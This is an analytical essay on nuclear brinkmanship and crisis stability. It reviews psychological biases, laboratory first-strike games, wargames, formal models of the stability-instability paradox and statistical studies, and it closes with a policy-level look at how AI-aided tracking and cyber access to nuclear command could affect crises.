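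This bias is particularly harmful in brinkmanship. A rival who doesn't expect accidents is hard to frighten with the prospect of one, so the threat has less force than Schelling supposed. If an accident does happen, the rival thinks it was deliberate, which makes it more dangerous.

### Taking risks to avoid losses

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or think they ought to have. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of winning 4,000. But 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble would lose them 3,200 on average.

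A leader who sees retreat as a certain loss may take risks to avoid it that he would never take to gain the same thing. Both sides in a crisis can be in this position at once. At Kargil, India wanted back the mountain posts it had held the year before, and withdrawal was also a loss for the Pakistani generals whose men now occupied them.

Prospect theory predicts reckless choices mainly when a leader thinks that a large loss is already likely, as in Stein's case of Putin facing a sudden strategic defeat. People often overlook this condition when they apply the theory to nuclear crises. When a large loss was unlikely, Kahneman and Tversky found that people tended to act like someone buying insurance, and 83 per cent would rather lose 5 for certain than face a one in a thousand chance of losing 5,000. A small risk of nuclear war resembles this choice more than it resembles the 80 per cent gamble.

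### Overconfidence, anger and haste

People overestimate their influence over events, even purely random ones. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. She let some choose their ticket and gave the others one. When she later asked what price they would sell for, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Pauly and McDermott think leaders are more prone to this illusion than most people, partly because confident and narcissistic people are more likely to seek and gain power.

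Under the earlier formula for acceptable risk, the leader who would accept a 0.5 per cent risk of war for an even chance of winning will accept 0.9 per cent if he wrongly puts that chance at 90 per cent. His rival may be making the same mistake. If each believes he is 90 per cent likely to win, they can't both be right, and both will stay in the crisis longer than they should.

Anger can also affect how leaders judge risk. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people judge risks optimistically and are more willing to take them, while frightened people are more pessimistic and cautious. A leader's response to a provocation can therefore depend on whether it makes him more angry than afraid, and he may not know in advance which it will be.

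The desire for revenge also helps to make the threat of nuclear retaliation credible. Credibility is an old problem in deterrence theory because retaliating after a full nuclear attack would not bring back a country's cities, and a purely rational survivor might see no point in it. Pauly and McDermott (2023) note in *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* that few people nevertheless doubt that the victim would retaliate. Governments have deliberately used the expectation of revenge to deter attacks. In 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance".

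The same desire makes a limited nuclear war harder to stop. A government that fires one small weapon to shock its enemy into negotiating is counting on the enemy to reason calmly just after a nuclear attack. Pauly and McDermott think the attempt would probably fail and the nuclear exchanges would continue. Nobody has direct evidence, because no such war has happened.

Haste makes all of these errors harder to correct. Under time pressure people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, which Kahneman contrasted with slower, deliberate reasoning. Landau-Wells cites seven experiments in which people who felt wronged by another player escalated when they could respond reflexively. More time helps only if leaders use it to check their first reaction, which is why Pauly and McDermott want to require at least two people to agree before any nuclear launch.

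### Pretending to be mad

All these errors are forms of bounded rationality, in which limited time, information and attention, together with systematic biases, distort the decisions of someone trying to choose well. A leader who feigns irrationality, by contrast, is calculating and wants his rival to think he is unstable.

Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war" and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon called this his "madman theory". He told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that Nixon was out of control. The secret nuclear alert of October 1969 was part of the same strategy. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby.

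Nixon's attempt to intimidate Hanoi didn't work. Nguyen Co Thach, a Vietnamese diplomat involved in the peace talks, later said that Hanoi had seen Nixon trying to surprise it with a big stick. But Nixon was also bringing American troops home, so the stick was getting "smaller and smaller". The Soviet ambassador took Nixon's act as a sign of weakness.

The flights did create some real danger. Two bombers came so close to each other that Strategic Air Command later called the operation unsafe in a classified report. Nixon was bluffing when he acted irrational, but he also drank heavily, so he probably had less control of himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed.

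A convincing madman would also struggle to reassure his rival, because a leader who might do anything might attack even after the rival complied. Political scientist Roseanne McManus has compared leaders with different reputations. She finds that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence and sometimes hurts a leader in crises, though it can help under certain conditions. She argues that extreme attachment to one issue is more useful than general instability. This makes sense because a rival can hope to satisfy a leader who is fanatical about only one province.

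### First strikes in the laboratory

Economists and psychologists have used small games to study why people attack when they have nothing to gain. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) paired players who earned money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all earnings so far, earned far less in later rounds, and could never strike back. The attacker gained safety from the other player but no money.

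A player might attack out of spite or out of fear that the other player was spiteful. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate these motives from each other and from the effect of trust. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it led up to 80 per cent of players to strike. Hostility fell considerably where players came to trust each other.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) supports the finding about fear with a separate experiment. Its 176 participants played in real time, and each could pay a small cost to impose a larger one on an opponent who had the same power. The researchers had sorted them into "minimal groups", which have no history of conflict. Participants again attacked out of fear, not spite. They attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders, so an opponent's ability to hurt them first was enough to prompt attacks,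 even without existing hostility. The experiment can't show how much hatred would add between real rivals, who do have a history of conflict.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to the first-strike game. Players faced the same opponent for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve, they earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend 1 dollar on a rocket (called a "token" in the instructions). A strike cost 1.50 dollars. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all previous lottery earnings, kept only 10 per cent of later ones, and could no longer attack. If the player with fewer rockets struck, he ruined only himself. If they had the same number, a strike by either ruined both, as under MAD.

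Players who cared only about money and expected the same of their opponents would never have bought a rocket or struck. The experimenters compared four versions:

| Version | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Each player could see how many rockets the other had | The standard for comparison |
| Hidden | Neither could see the other's rockets | Far fewer strikes, but no significant fall in rocket purchases |
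| Asymmetry | One player started with half a rocket, so the two could never be equal | Far more strikes |
| Trade | Players earned their money by bargaining with each other | Fewer strikes, but not necessarily less arming |

Hiding the number of rockets can discourage a strike in this game. A player who can see that he is one rocket ahead knows that he can strike safely, but if the numbers are hidden, he has to worry that a strike will ruin him. Governments, by contrast, usually regard openness about weapons as stabilising.

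But in the game, a lead of one rocket lets a player completely disarm the opponent, and no nuclear power with submarines at sea is that vulnerable. The experiment is a better guide to rivals who could destroy each other's forces than to rivals with a second-strike capability. It also doesn't isolate fear as well as the first two, because a player might strike simply to avoid paying for more rockets.

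*War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, this one on shifting power. Two players divided a pot of tokens in each of 21 periods. They could share it equally or challenge, which shrank the pot and split the rest according to their strength. Over the 21 periods, the rising player's strength grew from 0.2 to 0.8, while the established player's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The starting pot shrank from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 in one version, grew from 10,000 to 30,000 in another, and stayed at 20,000 in a third.

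Conflict was most common when the pot was shrinking and least common when it was growing, although standard theory predicts the same behaviour in all three cases. Under that theory, the established player should challenge in the first eight periods and the rising player in the last eight, with peace between. The experimenters explain the difference by the psychological burden of challenging and by players' expectation that the other player would return good treatment. Whatever the exact cause, players' prospects affected their willingness to fight.

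Experiments with students playing for small sums can test an explanation of this kind. The first two games show that two people can end up fighting without greed or hatred if each can disarm the other by moving first, which is the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. The 80 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that a president would launch. Lottery earnings in the arms-race game could not exceed 41 Australian dollars, and no lives were at stake. Heads of state have advisers, can telephone each other, and usually know a good deal about the rival's past behaviour. Some differences between leaders and students should make leaders more careful, but others, such as exhaustion and the fear of losing office, might not.

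### Wargames and surveys

Wargames with officials involve people more like those who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Pauly's 2018 study examined 26 political-military games that American policymakers and other strategic experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain their reluctance.

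But officials don't always agree. In a secret American exercise in 2016, an adversary used a tactical nuclear weapon. Stein reports that senior officials in the Obama administration urged a nuclear response, while their deputies recommended a conventional one. So the choice may depend on who takes part in the decision. Players in such games also know the missiles are imaginary, which could make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis, or more concerned to look responsible in front of their colleagues.

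The American public seems less reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 on a survey experiment about an imaginary war with Iran. Respondents could support a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Close to 60 per cent approved of the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when it would kill 2 million. Psychologists call such insensitivity to large death tolls "psychic numbing".

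The result is a reason to doubt that public opinion would restrain an angry president, although respondents' answers had no real consequences and Iran in this scenario could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also suggests that the restraint in the wargames may have come more from the players' knowledge and sense of responsibility than from a moral taboo that everyone shares.

### When fear makes leaders cautious

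Rovner thinks that leaders have a special fear of nuclear weapons, and that this fear explains much of their restraint. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened nuclear war during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 but privately worried about having to carry out the threat. As the crisis worsened, Eisenhower looked for alternatives, including giving up the disputed islands. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war would do to Europe. Eisenhower and Brezhnev both led governments willing to use conventional force.

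These anecdotes may overrepresent leaders who lost their nerve in private, because they make better stories than leaders who felt nothing. But the anecdotes fit the record of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both became more willing to compromise as the danger grew.

Fear led players to attack in the laboratory but seems to have held presidents back, perhaps because an attack could achieve less for the presidents. In the first-strike game, attacking first removed the threat. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could be sure of destroying all the other's weapons, so an attack would have brought on the disaster they feared. A leader who thought that his own missiles were about to be destroyed, and that firing them would save something, would be closer to the frightened players' position.

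## Do more destructive weapons make leaders more careful?

The fear that Eisenhower and Brezhnev felt suggests that leaders care how destructive a weapon is. It is harder to say how much more careful a more destructive weapon makes them. Under the earlier formula for acceptable risk, v/(v + D), a leader who gains 1 by winning and loses 99 in a war will accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. If he would lose 999 in a war, his limit falls to 0.1 per cent.

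His expected loss hardly changes, though. A 1 per cent chance of losing 99 is an expected loss of 0.99, and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 999 is an expected loss of 0.999. A leader who runs the greatest risk he will accept has an expected loss about equal to the prize's value to him, however destructive the weapons are.

More destructive weapons lower the risk of war that both a leader and his rival will accept, so the leader can win with less danger. A naval exercise may now frighten a government that would once have yielded only to a blockade. Brinkmanship also becomes rarer if leaders can't make the danger as small as they would like. Suppose every blockade carries at least a 0.5 per cent risk of war. The leader with 99 to lose might order one. The leader with 999 to lose never would, but he might still order an alert that carries a 0.05 per cent risk.

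The answer is more encouraging in the game of chicken. In the earlier version, each driver lost 10 in a crash and defied one time in ten, so they crashed in one game in a hundred. If each driver loses 100 in a crash and nothing else changes, each defies one time in a hundred and they crash in one game in ten thousand. Crashes are ten times as bad but happen a hundredth as often, so the average damage falls by 90 per cent.

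But more destructive weapons can also encourage a challenge by making the defender more likely to give way. Suppose a challenger gains 1 if the defender gives way. If the defender resists, there is a 2 per cent chance of war, and otherwise the challenger gains nothing. If the challenger loses 99 in a war and half of all defenders resist, the expected value of a challenge is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 99, or about −0.5. If the loss rises to 199 and fear of war leaves only one defender in ten willing to resist, the expected value rises to about +0.5. With a loss of 1,999, a challenge is a bad idea again, even if only one defender in ten resists.

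### When the world has more to lose than its leaders

A leader can lose his life, his family and his country, and beyond that point a bigger war adds little to his own loss, though the loss to everyone else can keep growing. An accident also doesn't become less likely just because its consequences would be worse. The 46-cent chip that failed in 1980 would have failed just as easily if each warhead had been ten times as powerful.

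In this invented example, winning is worth 1 to the leader, his own loss cannot exceed 999, and the chance of accidental war is 0.05 per cent whatever he does.

| Leader's loss in a war | World's loss in a war | Risk he will accept | World's expected loss from his gamble | World's expected loss from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 999 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| 999 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50 |

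Between the first two rows, the leader becomes more careful in proportion to the destructiveness of the weapons, so the expected harm from his gamble stays at 10. In the last row, he has no reason to become even more careful, so the expected harm from his gamble rises tenfold. The expected harm from accidents rises with each row.

This result depends on the leader not caring at all about the extra deaths. If he counted even 1 per cent of the world's loss as his own, he would accept only a 0.05 per cent risk in the last row, and the expected harm from his gamble would be 50. It could never exceed 100, however destructive the weapons became. Even slight concern for strangers would therefore limit the expected harm, provided that concern grows with the number of strangers at risk. The survey about Iran gives reason to doubt that it does, because support for a strike was much the same at 100,000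 and 2 million deaths. Governments can also respond to higher stakes by making accidents less likely, but this takes deliberate effort.

### How fast the danger grows

In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) found that the total risk doesn't depend on how fast the danger grows, which he called "the neutrality of escalation."

Suppose a leader will leave a crisis once he has run a total risk of 2 per cent. He stays for about twenty days if each day carries a 0.1 per cent risk, and for two days if each carries 1 per cent. His total risk is the same in both cases, provided he knows the daily risk, can get out when he wants to, and doesn't mind how long the crisis lasts. If he thinks the daily risk is 0.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent, he stays for twenty days and runs a total risk of about 18 per cent.

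Neutrality concerns how fast the danger builds, and it gives no reason to think the size of the disaster is irrelevant. A leader who fears a worse war can still choose to run a lower total risk.

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, place Nalebuff's model in a class they call "contests of nerves", in which the sides compete by raising the risk of war. They prove that in every game of this class, a side more willing to face war takes greater risks and does at least as well on average. This result can fail when the risky measures have drawbacks besides the risk of war. In one example, a defender can choose a measure with a 5 per cent risk of war or a more effective one with a 20 per cent risk. The defender who fears war less takes the safer measure, because its other drawbacks are much smaller for him than for a weaker defender. A leader's choice of the safer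 course therefore doesn't show that he is more afraid of war.

### Does nuclear stability make smaller wars safer?

In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) trace the stability-instability paradox to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's work in the 1960s. The paradox is that if neither side would let a war turn nuclear, both can fight a conventional one without much fear. The scholar Charles Glaser summarised the worry as the idea that MAD "makes the world safe for conventional war".

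In the stability-instability paradox, "stability" means that a conventional war is unlikely to become nuclear, which is different from crisis stability. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) adds that the likelihood of escalation is a matter of what decision-makers believe, which can change. Jervis doubted the paradox would have much effect, because a challenger could never be sure that a small war would stay under control.

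Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports Snyder's logic with a formal model. When one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes far less likely, because both sides can see that it might lead to nuclear war. Governments therefore face an unpleasant choice, since measures that make nuclear use less likely in a crisis may also remove a reason to avoid the crisis.

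The model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) leads to what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that a less stable nuclear balance makes large conflicts less likely but small ones more likely. In the model, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. Using more force improves its chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely.

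In an example with invented numbers, winning is worth 1 and nuclear war is worth −99. A raid has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war. A full offensive has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 0.5 per cent risk. The raid is worth about 0.2 and the offensive about 0.3, so a rational state launches the offensive. If the offensive's risk of nuclear war rises to 1 per cent, its value falls to about −0.2, and the state chooses the raid.

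Snyder and Powell agree that large wars become less likely when they are more likely to turn nuclear, but they disagree about small wars. As Bailo and Goldsmith explain Powell's reasoning, Pakistan could risk a small war such as Kargil because India was afraid to respond with its whole army. The risk of nuclear war protects the weaker side from the punishment that would otherwise deter it. It also gives a weak state a good reason to want nuclear weapons, since they turn a contest of strength, which it would lose, into a contest of resolve.

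Powell also found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A challenger may be able to ease the trade-off by finding an operation that can succeed without crossing the threshold for escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) treats having such an operation as one of two conditions for coercing a nuclear-armed rival by conventional means.

### Fewer wars, but more decisive ones

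Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes Powell's assumption that using more force always makes nuclear escalation more likely. A war between equals can drag on, and every extra week gives soldiers and warning systems more chances to make a catastrophic mistake. Overwhelming force can end the war before that happens.

In Schram's model, a defender chooses how strong an army to build, a challenger decides whether to try to take a disputed territory, and the defender then gives it up or fights. Neither side would launch a nuclear attack deliberately. If p is the defender's chance of winning, n the rate at which accidents turn the fighting nuclear, and a the speed at which conventional fighting settles the matter, the chance that a war becomes nuclear is

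n / (n + a/(p(1 − p)))

With n = 0.04 and a = 1, a conflict between evenly matched armies has a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the chance of nuclear war falls to 0.36 per cent.

To prevent a challenge, the defender needs an army strong enough to make fighting a bad choice for the challenger. The defender must also be willing to fight, and the challenger will check whether it is. Nuclear risk helps deter the challenger but makes the defender less willing to fight. Let v be the value of the territory to each side, c the loss from conventional fighting per unit of time, and N the loss from nuclear war. The challenger stays away if p is at least av/(c + nN), and the defender will fight if p is at least 1 − av/(c + nN). The next table shows the results for a = 1, c = 10 and N = 250.

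| Value of the territory to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs, with no nuclear risk | Chance it needs when n = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No army is strong enough | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |

Nuclear risk lets a defender deter an attack with a smaller army when both sides care a great deal about the territory. If neither cares very much, the defender needs a bigger army than it would without that risk, because it won't risk nuclear war unless it is nearly sure to win. Schram thinks nuclear risk helped the defender in West Germany. In Vietnam, using tactical nuclear weapons might have forced the United States to send even more troops to make the added danger worth accepting.

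In the model, war becomes rarer as nuclear risk rises, partly because defenders deter more challenges and partly because they give in to more of them. Some of the peace therefore comes from conquests that nobody resists, which anyone who only counted wars would mistake for successes of deterrence.

When two sides that both value the prize highly go to war, the defender wants the war to be short. Nuclear risk leads a defender that would otherwise have had much better than even odds of winning to use more force, and one with poor odds to use less. If the armies are close to equal, the risk could lead the defender to use either more force or less.

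Schram applies this to Hungary in 1956, when revolutionaries overthrew the communist government and the Soviet Union feared that the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. Moscow sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the revolution in about eight days. A government that always responded to nuclear danger with restraint would have sent fewer troops. But even without nuclear danger, Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to use overwhelming force, since they wanted to win quickly and discourage revolts elsewhere. The case therefore fits Schram's theory but isn't strong evidence for it.

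The model also measures danger mostly by how long a war lasts. Schram acknowledges that a large first strike or hurried decisions might make escalation more likely, but leaves this for later research. The fighting in May 2025 lasted only four days, but it included strikes near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear organisation. If the most dangerous moment comes when one side tries to win quickly, more force could shorten both the war and the warning time. The model also excludes crises like Cuba, where the nuclear danger arose without a conventional war.

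### What the statistical tests found

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that disputes and wars are more likely when only one of two states has nuclear weapons. As the stability-instability paradox predicts, the odds of war fall steeply when both have them, but the two states take more risks in smaller disputes.

The political scientists Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015, accounting for whether each pair of states had fought before. They found that pairs of nuclear states were no more prone to conflict than other pairs, which does not support the paradox. They also reported that nuclear weapons embolden the states that own them, but *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* found that this effect weakened under methods that allow for differences between pairs of states. Its more robust result was that other states are less likely to start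 military disputes with nuclear-armed ones.

Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010 help explain why these studies disagree. They scored the severity of conflict between each pair of states in each year from 0, for no conflict, to 7, the highest score in the data.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Years of data, all pairs combined | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
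| One has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The last column shows 25 times as much conflict among nuclear pairs, but this does not measure the effect of the weapons. Most of the pairs without nuclear weapons are states like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. States with dangerous enemies are also more likely to build nuclear weapons, so the hostility may explain the weapons. Even among the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, including allies such as Britain and France. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the conflict among nuclear pairs but only 2 per cent of the years.

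Including every pair of states in the world gives a researcher a huge but mostly irrelevant sample, while keeping only real rivals leaves very few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith studied three pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They used a technique called synthetic control, which combined data from other pairs of states to estimate how much conflict each pair would have had without nuclear weapons on both sides. Only one of the three had the extra conflict that the paradox predicts.

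This is probably a fairer test than comparing India and Pakistan with the average pair of states, but three cases can't settle a general theory. The result also depends on how researchers separate large conflicts from small ones. Powell counts Kargil as a low-level conflict, although it killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war in these datasets. So the same fighting can support his version of the paradox or count as evidence against the nuclear peace.

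Detailed histories have not resolved the dispute either. The political scientist Paul Kapur cites India's army chief during Kargil, who said India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control mainly to win international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have held back for that reason, so fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the main cause. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot show who is right.

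### How strong is the case for a nuclear peace?

The great powers fought two world wars in thirty-one years and then none in the next eighty-one. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for more than four decades, armed themselves for a war in Europe, and went through several crises of the sort that had led to war before 1945. People who credit nuclear weapons with preventing another world war assume only that leaders, however unwise or selfish, can see that a large war might destroy their own countries.

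The theories in this section support defenders of nuclear deterrence on the most important point. Powell, Trager and Schram make different assumptions, but all find that nuclear danger makes large conventional wars less likely, and Rauchhaus's results agree. The disputed findings mostly concern smaller conflicts, and a world with more border clashes but no world wars could still be much safer than the world before 1945.

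India and Pakistan seem to fit this pattern. They fought large wars in 1965 and 1971, and since both acquired nuclear weapons, their fighting has been shorter or more confined. But they also fought no large war between 1971 and about 1990, before they had a nuclear balance. With so few wars, it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of India's victory in 1971.

Even if nuclear weapons usually prevent major wars, they could kill more people than they save if a rare failure is deadly enough. Suppose they prevent one war a century on the scale of the Second World War, which killed perhaps 70 million people. That saves an average of 700,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, the weapons save more lives than they take only if the annual chance of such a war is below 0.07 per cent. In the 2024 survey, the superforecasters' median was slightly below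 that figure and the experts' was well above it. But both groups were forecasting any nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, and many such wars would kill far fewer than a billion.

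## Which features of AI-enabled attack would make crises more dangerous?

The danger an AI-enabled attack adds to a crisis depends on whether striking first gives an advantage, how fast the attack unfolds, whether the victim can tell who did it, how many states or groups could do it, and whether anyone ordered it. Greater destructiveness at least gives leaders a reason to be careful, whereas these features can press them to act quickly or put the decision out of their control. An AI-guided operation that disabled a country's nuclear command system might kill nobody, yet it could frighten that country's leaders more than a bigger warhead would.

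### When attack has the advantage

Jervis's classic 1978 account of attack and defence starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the same weapons serve for both. Forts do little to threaten a state's neighbours, but tanks could be meant to repel an invasion or to launch one.

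Jervis distinguished the cost of attack from the benefit of striking first. Rivals tend to enter an arms race if a dollar spent on attack can overcome a dollar spent on defence. If the side that strikes first gains a large advantage with the forces it already has, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned.

Leaders act on their beliefs about these advantages, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In 1914 European governments expected a quick offensive to win, so each had a reason to move before its enemies did. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an enormous advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches.

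Nobody can defend a country against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argued that second-strike capabilities have much the same effect as strong defences, because each side can protect its own missiles without threatening the other's. AI would therefore do the most harm to crisis stability if it let one side find or disable the other's nuclear forces.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, respond to critics who say the balance between attack and defence can't be defined or measured. They compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the amount of damage, the power to coerce and the difficulty of an attack, and doubts that a single verdict on the balance is very useful. In a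 crisis the gain from striking first matters most, and a technology could favour the defender on cost but still reward a surprise attack.

A greater advantage for the attacker isn't always worse, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. A very large advantage makes war likely but shorter and cheaper. But even a short war between nuclear rivals could destroy several cities if a few missiles survived the first strike.

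### Could AI find the missiles?

A counterforce attack targets a rival's weapons and command system, not its cities. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. Better guidance has raised this to about 90 per cent, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the newer one.

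States can also protect missiles by moving and hiding them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile launchers. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made hiding harder. They add that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But they concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

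AI could help find missile launchers by searching more images and signals than human analysts could examine. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, says that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, already provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to American car insurers, who use a phone app to learn when and how a customer drives. The comparison is reasonable for a missile crew that carelessly carries phones, but it is weak for a submarine, because drivers choose to install the app in exchange for a discount, while a submarine crew tries to give off no signal at all.

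Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, very advanced AI might detect a submarine's wake or tiny changes in water temperature, but AI would probably also help the side that hides. Underwater drones could imitate submarines, and fake images could corrupt a satellite feed. In Ukraine both armies already use decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signature of real weapons, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them.

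Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom the essay quotes, thinks it is far from clear what would happen if deception became more effective than detection. An attacker who couldn't trust his own sensors would have less reason to strike first. But rivals who couldn't count each other's weapons might build more of their own and spy more aggressively.

So far, the evidence for better accuracy and battlefield decoys is much stronger than the evidence that AI can find submarines. Even if a laboratory solved that problem, a navy would need years to build the sensors and train people to use them. Perry World House argues that military organisations absorb AI much more slowly than the technology advances.

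An attacker would also need nearly perfect results. If a state has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 82 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a decoy that fools a sensor once will probably fool it again. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough.

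The optimists may be right about the attacker but underestimate how fear would change the defender's behavior. The owner of those 20 launchers doesn't know how good its rival's tracking is, or whether the rival's leaders overrate it. The owner may therefore scatter the launchers early in a crisis, give local commanders authority to fire them, or plan to use them before they are destroyed. AI-aided tracking could make a crisis more dangerous in this way long before it was good enough to make a disarming strike sensible.

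More launchers, better decoys and submarines would reduce this fear. Lieber and Press warn that cutting arsenals could increase it by leaving an attacker fewer targets to destroy. They expect the strongest powers to keep their forces safe, while states with small arsenals struggle to do so.

### Secret access to a rival's nuclear command

A state could also try to stop its rival's missiles by interfering with the system that commands them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that such operations would make war more likely in a brinkmanship crisis. A government can show off its missiles to frighten a rival, but it must keep its access to the rival's command system secret, because a rival who learned of it would shut it off.

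Suppose that a leader who would accept a 1 per cent risk of war gains secret access to his rival's systems, and believes this gives him a 90 per cent chance of blocking the rival's missiles. If he expects to lose nothing when the missiles are blocked, his expected loss in a war falls by 90 per cent, and he will accept a risk of about 9 per cent. The rival doesn't know about the access, so he still expects the leader to give way at 1 per cent, and holds out. The leader can't explain his new confidence without losing the access.

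*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study how people respond to such access. Many players had military, government or academic experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

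Some teams learned they had secret access that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some learned that the neighbour had the same access to their own system.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system | 41% | 21% |
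| Access, and a weakness in its own system | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness in its own system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Much of the literature predicts that a state with a vulnerable command system will fire early, for fear of losing the ability to fire. The teams with only a weakness held back instead, and some of their players said this was because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. Access made teams bolder. Of the teams with access and no weakness, 45 per cent used it in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second. Teams also considered air strikes and special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

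A slower and less obvious effect of the weakness was that many teams tried to get around it by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by making the launch automatic. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system as well as for a nuclear attack. Under that order, a cyber operation meant to prevent a nuclear launch could cause one.

If the teams were split evenly, each group had fewer than 30, so the 21 per cent is about six teams. The designers also made the cyber weapon more powerful than any state is likely to have, to study the worst case. And the teams had no live opponent, so the game is better evidence about the temptation to attack than about the panic an attack might cause. It can't show what a government would do if it discovered intruders in its nuclear command system during a crisis.

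The layout of a command network can affect the risk of both deliberate and accidental escalation. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that a highly centralised command system can encourage deliberate escalation, because a rival could do so much damage by disabling one part of it. If conventional and nuclear forces share a network, an attack meant only for the conventional forces can look like the start of a nuclear attack. She thinks the most dangerous attacks are those that exploit leaders' trust in their data.

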